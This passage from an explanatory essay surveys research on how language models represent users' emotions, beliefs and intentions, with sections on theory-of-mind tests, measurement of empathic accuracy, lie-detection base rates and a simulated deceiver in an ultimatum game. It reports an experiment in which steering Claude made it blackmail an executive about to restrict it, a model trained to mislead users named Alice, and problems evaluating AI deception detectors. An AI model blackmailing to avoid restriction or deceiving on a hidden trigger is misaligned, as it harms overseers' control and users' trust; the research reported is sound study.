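These results make it less likely that language models routinely build a demographic profile of the user, at least from a single conversation. But models can still treat users differently. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question about what salary to ask for, the recommended figure varied by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged only $342. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the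 user's demographic group did. A model could therefore give men and women different advice on average because they tend to raise different topics, without having estimated anyone's gender.

### Feelings, and whose they are

A person's age and education stay the same throughout a conversation, but their feelings change from line to line. Because a conversation has two speakers, a model also needs some way to tell whose feelings are whose. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

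The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

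The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they have just taken some Tylenol, feel great and have no more pain. Changing one digit, so that the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, raises activity along the "terrified" vector in the later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector reflects the model's assessment of the danger. Reading it as the user's feeling would be a mistake, because the user isn't terrified.

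To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that a sensible assistant would not answer with the same emotion, such as an angry complaint about an unhelpful answer. On the user's words, the emotion vectors mostly reflected what the user seemed to feel. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, they reflected the tone of the coming reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the reply's emotion, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

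In this test, the same vectors represent each speaker's emotion in turn, but the test doesn't show whether the model still represents the user's emotion while it writes its own reply. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the user and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed a separate direction for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The direction for the assistant's emotion while the assistant speaks was very similar to the one for the user's emotion while the user speaks. The direction for the listener's emotion was nearly at right angles to both, so the model can represent the speaker's and the listener's emotions independently.

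While Claude replies, it represents the user's feelings separately from its own voice. It sorts feelings by who is speaking and has no representation specific to the user, since dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. The representation of the other speaker's feelings also seems to include how the current speaker might react.

Sofroniew and colleagues also did not find a lasting record of anyone's mood. The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words. If a text describes one friend as calm and another as anxious, the vector for each friend's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that friend, which suggests that the model retrieves the emotion when it is relevant.

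Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting record of characters' emotions with another probe, which they trained on dialogues that included characters who hide their feelings. The probe chose among fifteen emotions and was right 71% of the time for openly expressed feelings and 76% for hidden ones, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that produced the strongest readings had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training dialogues, as the word counts had with GPT-3.5's characters.

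The emotion vectors influence the model's behavior. In one experiment, an assistant learns that the executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector to the activations of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it blackmail him more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it do so less often. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Because the experiment concerns the assistant's own conduct, it is weaker evidence that the model's replies depend on its estimate of how the user feels.

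### What an opponent knows and plans

Games make it easier to check whether a model has correctly represented someone's beliefs or plans, because the experimenter knows all the hidden information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) on a repeated game with two choices, a form of poker, and a word game called The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon tries to deceive the others into thinking it knows the word too.

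Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before each model chose its move, and compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers to direct questions. The probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons, including the opponent's card in poker and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, which required a different method of reading the activations.

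They also ran the kind of check that Garg recommends, training a classifier as simple as their probes on the raw information in the prompt. It came close to the probes only in predicting how often an opponent would choose each action, which mostly requires counting past moves. It was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, which requires combining several facts. The models must have done some of that combining themselves, though they often then chose moves that did not suit the result.

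Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean the best estimate a linear probe can recover, which is less than most philosophers would require. The opponents were programs or other language models rather than people. A customer's intentions are more complicated than a card or a fixed strategy, and researchers could not randomly assign them to her a few hundred times.

### The standard tests of theory of mind

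Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most researchers therefore test theory of mind by asking models questions about stories that psychologists wrote to test children and adults.

In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A program called ExploreToM generates such stories. In one, Anne is in the kitchen when Beth salts an apple, and the question is whether Anne knows that the apple is salted.

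A faux pas test describes someone who unknowingly says something hurtful, such as a guest who criticises the curtains that her host has just bought. To answer correctly, the reader has to see that the remark was hurtful and that the guest did not know the curtains were new. The strange stories test whether the reader can explain why a character says something that is not literally true, or that is true but meant to mislead. In one, a captured soldier knows that the enemy expects him to lie about where his army's tanks are, so he tells the truth. To explain his answer, the reader has to represent what he thinks the enemy will think, the same extra layer that the refund assistant needed.

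Language models went from failing false-belief tasks to passing many of them within a few years. Michal Kosinski gave eleven models 40 of these tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The older models solved none, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

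Tomer Ullman had already shown that such results could be fragile. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made small changes to items from an earlier version of Kosinski's work. In one original item, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate, although she could see the popcorn, apparently because the model had learned how such stories usually go.

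*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas because it was too cautious to conclude that the speaker didn't know what made the remark offensive. When asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered correctly. Llama 2 beat people on faux pas, but probably because it tended to say that speakers didn't know whether or not they did, so neither model's faux pas score was a good measure of what it could infer.

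The same doubts apply to newer models with higher scores. Models learn from text full of similar stories, so they may recognise the pattern without working out what anyone believes. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a correct inference in a story doesn't show that the model would use it to make a sensible decision.

### Acting on what someone else believes

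Newer tests have the model take part in the situation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by asking the model to give Sally a false belief about where an object is, without telling her anything. The model can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, so it has to let Sally see the object in one place, then send her out before moving it. Some goals add another layer of belief, such as making one person believe that another believes something. A model that can do this could also deceive a person without saying anything.

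The test has 600 tasks, each with up to three such goals to achieve at once. GPT-5 completed about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to the human level, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were below it, and two older Claude Haiku models came last. The comparison with people is rough, because the participants could drag figures around on a screen, and Slater and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two easy practice tasks. People's performance varied less than any model's between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding.

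Every task also had a version that asked ordinary questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of having to act. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. Question tests may therefore overstate how well some models can act on what they infer, and it is hard to tell which models without running both versions.

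All of these models found it harder to bring about false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, but there may be a simpler explanation. Causing a false belief requires hiding something from a person, while causing a true one only requires letting her look.

Rocca and colleagues replaced the story with a coordination task. Two language models each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a carpenter, and the words are "recipe", "timber", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is "knife", which relates to both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, they should both choose "timber". The chef has to ignore "knife", because the carpenter doesn't know that it relates to both of them. If neither knows the other's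 profession, "time" is the best choice, because it is a common word with no link to either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game when both players knew each other's profession and when only one did. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so in only about 20% to 30% of the games where one player didn't know the other's profession. When neither player knew, nearly all models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew. A common mistake was to assume that the other player had the same information.

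Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues also used it to generate the scenarios, so it was playing with words it had associated with each profession. The smaller models' failures are still informative, because many of these models described the rules correctly and then misstated who knew what.

Other researchers use games in which predicting the opponent helps a player score higher. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. To do well, a player had to consider how its own behaviour would change what the employer expected. Some models also played with a prompt that made them predict the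 employer's choice before making their own. The table gives the average payoff per round.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, earned about as much as the 67 human participants, while all the others earned significantly less. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many layers of "she thinks that I think" it took into account (its depth of mentalising) and outperformed people. Sohail and colleagues collected their data in 2025, so newer models may well do better.

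Every model earned a higher payoff when it had to predict the employer's choice first, but not always because its predictions were good. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the choice correctly more often than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did significantly worse, though Gemini's payoff still rose by more than half.

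## How accuracy is measured, and what the measure can hide

Anyone who judged Gemini 2.0 Flash by its earnings in the inspection game would have overrated its model of the employer. Every figure for how accurately a machine models minds depends on the ground truth, the record of the target's state that researchers compare the machine's answers with. Researchers can get this record by asking the target, asking onlookers, creating the state themselves, or waiting to see what the target does. A target who is deceiving someone can make any of these records misleading.

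### Asking the target

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known procedure for using a person's own report to measure empathic accuracy, which is how well someone infers what another person is thinking and feeling. The researchers film a person in a conversation. She then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. Observers watch the same recording, paused at the same points, and write down their guesses. Judges rate how close each guess comes to what she wrote, and an observer's score is the percentage of the available points that the guesses earn. Ickes has put the average at about 20% for strangers and 35% for close friends and married couples.

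Many recent studies use ratings instead of written thoughts. In *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, a storyteller rates how positive or negative she felt in each second of her video, observers rate how she felt in the same way, and the score is the correlation between her ratings and theirs. A second score measures how far apart their ratings of twelve emotions are. Neither score can be compared with Ickes's percentages, because an observer could closely follow the rise and fall of her mood without correctly guessing any of her thoughts.

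Language models do well on tests of this kind. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students did, although some of the students watched videos of the storytellers and could also use their faces and voices.

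Short, everyday texts are harder. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload their own posts and label each one with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as "neutral". For each of the 729 posts, six other people and five language models then tried to name the emotions its author had chosen. They were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of the emotions they named that the author had also chosen) and recall (the share of the emotions the author chose that they also named). A perfect score is 1.

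| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the author in age, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models scored higher because they named more emotions and so found more of the writer's, but each emotion they named was no more likely to be right. The ground truth is also in some doubt, because writers reported which emotions a post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, and those may not be the emotions they felt at the time.

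A target's own report can reveal a hidden purpose if she has stopped deceiving people by the time she gives it. Someone who bluffed during a filmed conversation may admit it to a researcher afterwards. But in Ickes's procedure she decides where to stop the recording, so she can skip the moment when she lied and still write nothing false. The customer with the working kettle has a stronger reason to keep quiet, since the shop could ask for its money back. If she says in a follow-up survey that her kettle broke and she was disappointed, an assistant that believed her will score as accurate about both her feelings and her beliefs.

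### Asking onlookers

Asking other people is often easier. Several of them read or watch the same material, each labels what the target seems to feel or intend, and researchers take the average or majority view. This measures how the target comes across to others, which may differ from her own account.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 1,200 descriptions of events that people had written about their own lives. The writer and five readers of each description answered 21 questions about how the writer saw the event. GPT-4's answers were closer to the average reader's than to the writer's on 20 of the 21. For instance, its agreement about how predictable the event had been was 0.69 with the average reader and 0.45 with the writer, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average reader's agreement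 with the writer was also about 0.45, so GPT-4 predicted the writer's answers about as well as the readers did, and probably shared many of their mistakes. Researchers who had only the readers' answers would have considerably overestimated how accurately GPT-4 predicted the writer's.

Researchers still use this kind of ground truth with recent models. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score emotions in psychotherapy sessions and checked its scores on 450 utterances against those of six human raters. Agreement averaged 0.74 out of 1. This is good evidence that the model scores emotions much as trained or attentive listeners would. But if a client speaks cheerfully to hide her despair from her therapist, and she convinces the raters too, a model that scores her as cheerful will agree with them perfectly.

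The kettle example has the same problem. Suppose the customer is lying, but six people read her messages and all decide that she is honest and mildly annoyed. Their judgment defines the right answer, so an assistant that agrees with them gets full marks and one that works out that she is lying is marked wrong. Developers who train an assistant on such labels would teach it to believe her. Adding more readers won't help if her story convinces them too.

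For some questions, though, onlookers' judgments are the right standard. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark for models' judgments. The models came close to the experts' level and were more reliable than crowdworkers. Whether a message comes across as empathic depends largely on how people receive it, and less on a hidden fact that experts could miss. Tak and Gratch similarly distinguish storytelling programs, which need to predict how most people would see a situation, from therapy programs, which need to identify how a particular person feels.

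### States that an experimenter creates

An experimenter can choose the mental state in advance instead of asking anyone about it. She might show people a frightening film, tell an actor to look afraid, or write a story about a character whose emotion she has chosen.

Models do very well on stories of this kind. Tak and Gratch also tested GPT-4 on 200 short stories that other researchers had written, each to convey one of 20 emotions without mentioning the character's reaction. People picked the intended emotion 65% of the time. GPT-4 rated each situation on 38 scales, such as how pleasant it was and who had caused it, and a classifier could identify the intended emotion from those ratings over 99% of the time. Using people's ratings, the classifier was right 57% of the time. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4 was in effect a single rater who gave much the same answers each time, while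 people disagree with one another. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people.

A character in such a story has only the feeling the writer gave her, and the writer chose the details to convey it. The high scores measure how well a model recognises typical situations. They poorly predict how it would do with a customer who reacts unusually or leaves out the important part.

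A researcher who assigns half the participants to lie knows exactly who lied, however convincing they were. But these participants have permission to lie and may have little to gain from it, while our customer chose to lie because she wanted the money. A detector that catches people who lie on request may not catch her. Assigned feelings are less certain than assigned lies, because a person told to feel confident may just feel awkward.

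### What a face reveals

Photographs of faces often have assigned labels too. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a secondary summary, reports results on NimStim, a set of photographs of people posing different emotions. GPT-4o named the right emotion 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. The models often mistook fear for surprise. An answer counted as right if it matched the emotion the person was posing, and people who pose anger try to make it recognisable.

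Facial expressions are less clear when nobody is posing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that facial movements reveal what a person feels, including studies of adults in Western cities, children and infants, people blind from birth, and people in remote cultures. According to Northeastern University, where Lisa Feldman Barrett works, the review found that expressions of the same emotion vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even between people going through the same event. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett says that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry, and otherwise move their faces in other meaningful ways. People also scowl when they are not angry, so software that classifies people as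 angry when they scowl would miss most anger and mislabel some people who are calm. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

Other researchers think faces are more informative than this. The opposing tradition, which *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* traces back to Darwin, holds that a small set of emotions is universal and that each has its own expression, such as raised cheeks and lip corners for happiness. The psychologist Dacher Keltner had already defended the universality of expressions against a newspaper article by Barrett. In the same journal issue as her review, he and his co-authors instead proposed replacing the usual six emotions with a map that has many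 more dimensions (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019, *Mapping the Passions*). If they are right, a scowl may be a poor sign of anger partly because "anger" covers too many different experiences.

Later evidence gives this view some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, collected in North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the emotional experiences people reported. This is consistent with the figure for scowls, because combinations of small movements can be informative on average even if no single expression identifies one person's emotion. The participants had little reason to hide their reactions, so the study does not show how often a smile meant to deceive succeeds.

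*From seeing to showing* points out that research has focused more on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them. The same is mostly true of studies of multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Dolan (2025), in *AI vision*, reports that GPT-4V evaluated social interactions in images and short videos much as human viewers did. In that comparison, the viewers' judgments again serve as the ground truth.

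*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) used photographs of people's eyes to examine the model's mistakes as well as its score. GPT-4o tended to make the same mistakes each time, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that the answer is right. With upright faces, its mistakes followed a pattern like people's. When the researchers turned the faces upside down, the pattern was different, which suggests that the model processed faces differently from people even when they were upright. Companies have since released newer models, which may well score higher. But a higher score on a posed face, or closer agreement with viewers, would still not measure what the person in the picture felt.

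### Waiting to see what the target does

Predictions about behaviour are the easiest to check, because the records usually exist already and nobody has to interpret them. Maia's designers can compare its predictions with the moves that chess players made, and a shop can look up whether a customer accepted her refund.

A customer who falsely claims that her kettle is faulty may then act just as an honest customer would, such as by accepting a refund. To tell the two apart, the shop needs to see her do something an honest customer would be unlikely to do, such as selling the kettle a week later as "in perfect working order". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this kind of conflict between words and actions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

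But the conflict will be found only if somebody looks for it. If the shop asks customers to send back their kettles only when the assistant flags them as possible liars, it will find honest customers who were wrongly flagged, but never liars whom the assistant missed. An assistant that flagged nobody would trigger no inspections, so it would have no recorded mistakes. To find the missed liars, the shop would have to inspect a random sample of kettles from customers the assistant didn't flag.

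### When most people are honest

Even with a perfect record of who lied, a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people ask for refunds and 50 of them are lying. The base rate of lying, which is how common it is in the group, is 5%. An assistant that assumes everyone is honest is 95% accurate, because it is right about the 950 honest people, but it catches none of the liars.

This is obvious from two other measures, sensitivity (the share of liars a detector catches) and specificity (the share of honest people it clears). The trusting assistant has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. The table compares it with a detector that scores 70% on both.

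| | Trusts everyone | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Liars caught, out of 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Honest people cleared, out of 950 | 950 | 665 |
| Right in total, out of 1,000 | 950 | 700 |

The detector is right about 250 fewer people, although it is the only one of the two that can tell liars from honest people at all. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each group is:

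accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

With a base rate of 5%, specificity counts nineteen times as much as sensitivity towards accuracy. For a detector to be more accurate than the trusting assistant, the liars it catches must outnumber the honest people it accuses. This one catches 35 liars, so it could accuse at most 34 of the 950 honest people, which would require a specificity of over 96%. It actually accuses 285. A developer who adjusts an assistant for the highest accuracy may therefore end up with one that believes everybody, which would be 95% accurate but detect no lies.

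The same terms apply to a single cue. By Barrett's figure, a scowl has a sensitivity of about 25% as a sign of anger, but that figure doesn't measure how many people who are not angry also scowl.

Now suppose the shop doesn't know who lied, so it scores the assistant against the judgments of onlookers, who recognise 10 of the 50 liars and believe everyone else. An assistant that trusts everyone agrees with the onlookers about 990 of the 1,000 people and scores 99%. A perfect detector would flag all 50 liars and disagree with the onlookers about the 40 who fooled them, so it would score 96%, lower than the assistant that catches nobody.

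### Deciding which statements are lies

To count 50 liars, the shop has to know what each customer believed when she wrote, and inspecting the kettles is not enough to establish that. The customer with the dead socket had a working kettle but honestly believed it was broken. Another customer may believe her kettle works and claim it is broken, unaware that it does have a fault. She would be trying to deceive the shop even though her claim was true.

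Researchers can often find out what a person believes. They can control what she sees, or ask her before she has any reason to lie. They can also usually assume that she wants ordinary things such as money, and then work out her beliefs from her actions. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that this is much harder with a language model. An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, desires and actions) can often infer the third. We can assume that a dog near unattended food wants it. But it is unclear which desires a language model has, if any, so researchers have to infer both its beliefs and goals from the same behaviour.

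They also have to rule out that the model is playing a role. Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a test of models' honesty, in which the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked it who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it frequently guessed a researcher working on AI safety or machine learning.

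A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they told it to stop role-playing a character from MASK, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably did change its belief about which model it was. If so, Gemini was in the same position as the customer with the dead socket.

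Some deceptive behaviour may involve no beliefs about the audience. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. It may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can try similar experiments on a language model by changing what it has been told about its audience, but each new prompt may also change the model's beliefs or cause it to role-play.

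It is also harder to tell what a model believes when it only holds conversations. If a customer says her kettle is broken and then boils water in it, we can conclude that the kettle works. When a chatbot contradicts itself, researchers have two statements and no action to help them decide between them. Models that operate software or carry out tasks provide more evidence, although Smith and colleagues warn that these models' behaviour also has more possible explanations. In some cases, several sets of beliefs may predict everything a system does equally well, and there may be no fact about which set it really has.

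Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on doubtful examples, such as role-play or simple reflexes, might also work on deliberate deception. But they argue that nobody can test this without some reliably labelled examples of deliberate deception.

The clearest labels of intent currently come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about its intention. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labeled "honest", and a detector that missed the deception would be scored as correct.

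## How a deceiver exploits an accurate model

The customer with the working kettle got her refund because the assistant had an accurate model of how honest customers write. If it couldn't recognize a genuine complaint, imitating one would have gained her nothing. A deceiver relies on the observer drawing the usual conclusion from a signal, so an observer that draws it more reliably is easier to mislead.

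### Adding a pretender

In the square with two exits, the observer considered only people heading for A and people heading for B. Suppose it now also considers a pretender, who wants to leave by B but walks as if he wanted A. It gives the pretender a prior of 0.05 and each of the other two types a prior of 0.475. The pretender and people heading for A step towards A with probability 0.8, while people heading for B do so with probability 0.2.

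| Steps towards A | Wants A | Wants B | Wants B, pretends to want A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| One | 73.8% | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Two | 85.6% | 5.4% | 9.0% |
| Very many | 90.5% | almost 0% | 9.5% |

The pretender's probability rises a little, but only because each step towards A counts against the people who openly want B. The observer can't use these steps to tell the pretender from the honest walker heading for A, because both take them equally often, so the honest walker stays 9.5 times as probable. The pretender's probability can therefore rise to at most 0.05 ÷ 0.525, or about 9.5%, once the observer has ruled out everyone else.

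If the observer gives the pretender a prior of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The observer is then 94% sure of A after two steps, as in the original example, and grows surer with each further step.

The pretender's task is easier when honest people behave more predictably. Suppose that people step towards their exit 99% of the time and that the observer knows this. After a single step by the pretender, the observer puts the probability of an honest walk to A at 90%, instead of 74% as before. The observer's model of honest walkers is correct in both cases.

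To tell a pretender from an honest walker, the observer needs to see an action that would make a pretender give up something he wants. Suppose a one-way gate stands on the path to A. Eight in ten people heading for A go through it, but only one in ten pretenders does, because going through cuts them off from B. If the walker goes through, the probability that he is a pretender drops from 9.5% to about 1.3%. If he stops short of the gate, it rises to about 32%. Seeing him join a long queue in front of exit A would not help if pretenders were as willing to stand in it as everyone else.

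### Agents that model other agents

The pretender in the square always plays the same part. A more capable deceiver would choose its behavior by predicting what the observer will conclude from it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated such a deceiver against an observer that models simpler opponents correctly.

The two agents differ in their depth of mentalising, the number of layers of "she thinks that I think", which Alon and colleagues count from −1. An agent at depth −1 reacts to what has just happened and treats other players' actions as part of its surroundings. An agent at depth 0 assumes that the others are at depth −1 and infers from their actions which kind they are, using the same calculation as an inverse planner. An agent at depth 1 assumes that the others are at depth 0, so it can represent what they believe about it and calculate how each of its actions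 would change that belief. In general, an agent at depth k assumes that the others are at depth k − 1.

The agents play an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money accordingly; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at depth 0 and knows of three kinds of sender, all at depth −1. One offers each of the eleven possible amounts equally often. The other two try to keep as much as they can and accept no less than a threshold, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. A threshold sender raises its offer after a rejection and, after an acceptance, never offers more than the receiver just accepted.

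The receiver does very well against these three senders. A threshold sender's first offer is nearly always close to zero, so the receiver soon recognises this type and rejects its offers until the sender will not raise them any further. With a random sender, a rejection has no effect on the next offer and only loses money, so the receiver accepts whatever it is offered.

The deceiver is a sender at depth 1 with one of the same two thresholds. If the receiver recognised that this sender cares about money, the receiver would hold out for more. But the deceiver can simulate the receiver, so it can calculate that the receiver would accept every offer from a sender it believed was random. The deceiver opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps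 accepting them and believing that the sender is random for all 12 rounds.

A random sender could also have made the low offers, so they do not expose the deceiver. A random sender is exactly as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular series of twelve. The opening offer has already counted heavily against both threshold senders. As with the walker heading for a café near exit A, the true answer is not on the list, so the receiver can be nearly certain of an entry that describes the sender badly.

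On average, the deceiver with the lower threshold kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one with the higher threshold kept 70% more. Both lost some money on the opening offer but recovered it in the later rounds.

The receiver would have scored very well on a test with the three simple senders, and its policy of accepting everything from a random sender is correct. The deceiver exploits that policy by imitating a random sender, but other types can serve the same purpose. According to Alon and colleagues, deception will occur whenever the list includes another type that the receiver treats more favourably than the deceiver's own.

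An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), describes a similar trick in a market. While the seller is watching, a buyer shows interest in an item she doesn't want. The seller misjudges her preferences and offers her the item she does want at a lower price.

In the ultimatum game, the deceiver has an unusual advantage because it knows how the receiver reasons, including how random its choices are. The 2024 version calls deception that relies on such knowledge "white-box". In "black-box" deception, the deceiver learns only by trial which inputs produce which responses. A dishonest customer would probably have to work this way, for instance by sending the shop many small claims and reusing the messages that led to payment. This takes time, and it works only if the assistant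 does not change its behaviour while she learns.

### Conditions for calling it deception

Alon and colleagues need a definition of deception that a program can apply to decide whether a sender has deceived a receiver. The 2024 version requires that the deceiver has a motive, that the deceiver causes the victim to hold a false belief, and that the victim suffers a loss.

The deceiver has a motive if deceiving is worth at least as much to it as any other way of playing:

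value of the deceptive policy ≥ value of any other policy

The victim has a false belief if, for some stretch of the game, it considers a wrong type at least as probable as the true one:

P(wrong type | history) ≥ P(true type | history)

The victim's loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned if it had been deep enough to see through the deception. Since the victim cannot calculate this, Alon and colleagues estimate it from the rewards the victim expected:

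estimated loss = reward received − reward expected

A negative figure means the victim did worse than its beliefs led it to expect. The 40% and 70% figures come from the same kind of comparison, made from the sender's side.

The second condition is easy to satisfy when the receiver's list omits the sender's true type. The receiver then gives that type zero probability, so it has a false belief about every sender at depth 1, even one that always makes fair offers. The other two conditions have to separate deceivers from honest senders that the receiver merely fails to recognise. The estimate of loss can't do this alone, because a receiver may also earn less than it expected when a random sender happens to make low offers.

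The 2026 version adds a fourth condition, that the deceiver must be deeper than the victim, which makes the link between depth and deception partly a matter of definition. Suppose the customer with the working kettle copies a message that got her neighbour a refund, without thinking about how the assistant reasons. She means the shop to believe something false and the shop loses money, so on the ordinary definition she is deceiving the assistant, even though she need not be deeper than it is.

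In another respect, the conditions are too broad. Alon and colleagues count the receiver as deceptive when it rejects a threshold sender's offers so that the sender will raise them, because this plants "false beliefs" in the sender's "mind" (their quotation marks). But a threshold sender only tracks the range of offers worth making and has no model of the receiver that could be false.

### How much of the disadvantage is logical

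Beyond reporting that their receiver lost, Alon and colleagues claim that no agent can correctly infer the intentions of an agent deeper than itself, because it would need to model itself from the other's point of view, which its own depth does not allow. They attribute this limit to the paradox of self-reference and conclude that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated". In the 2024 version they word one part of the claim more cautiously, saying only that such agents cannot make "generally correct" inferences about deeper ones.

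Suppose an observer is a fixed program that predicts which of two exits a walker will take. If the walker has a copy of the program and doesn't mind which exit he uses, he can run it and take the other exit. The program can't prevent this by simulating him first, because it would have to simulate him simulating it, and so on without end. A program that picked an exit at random would be right half the time, but no fixed rule would do better. It follows from logic, then, that no observer can read every possible target correctly.

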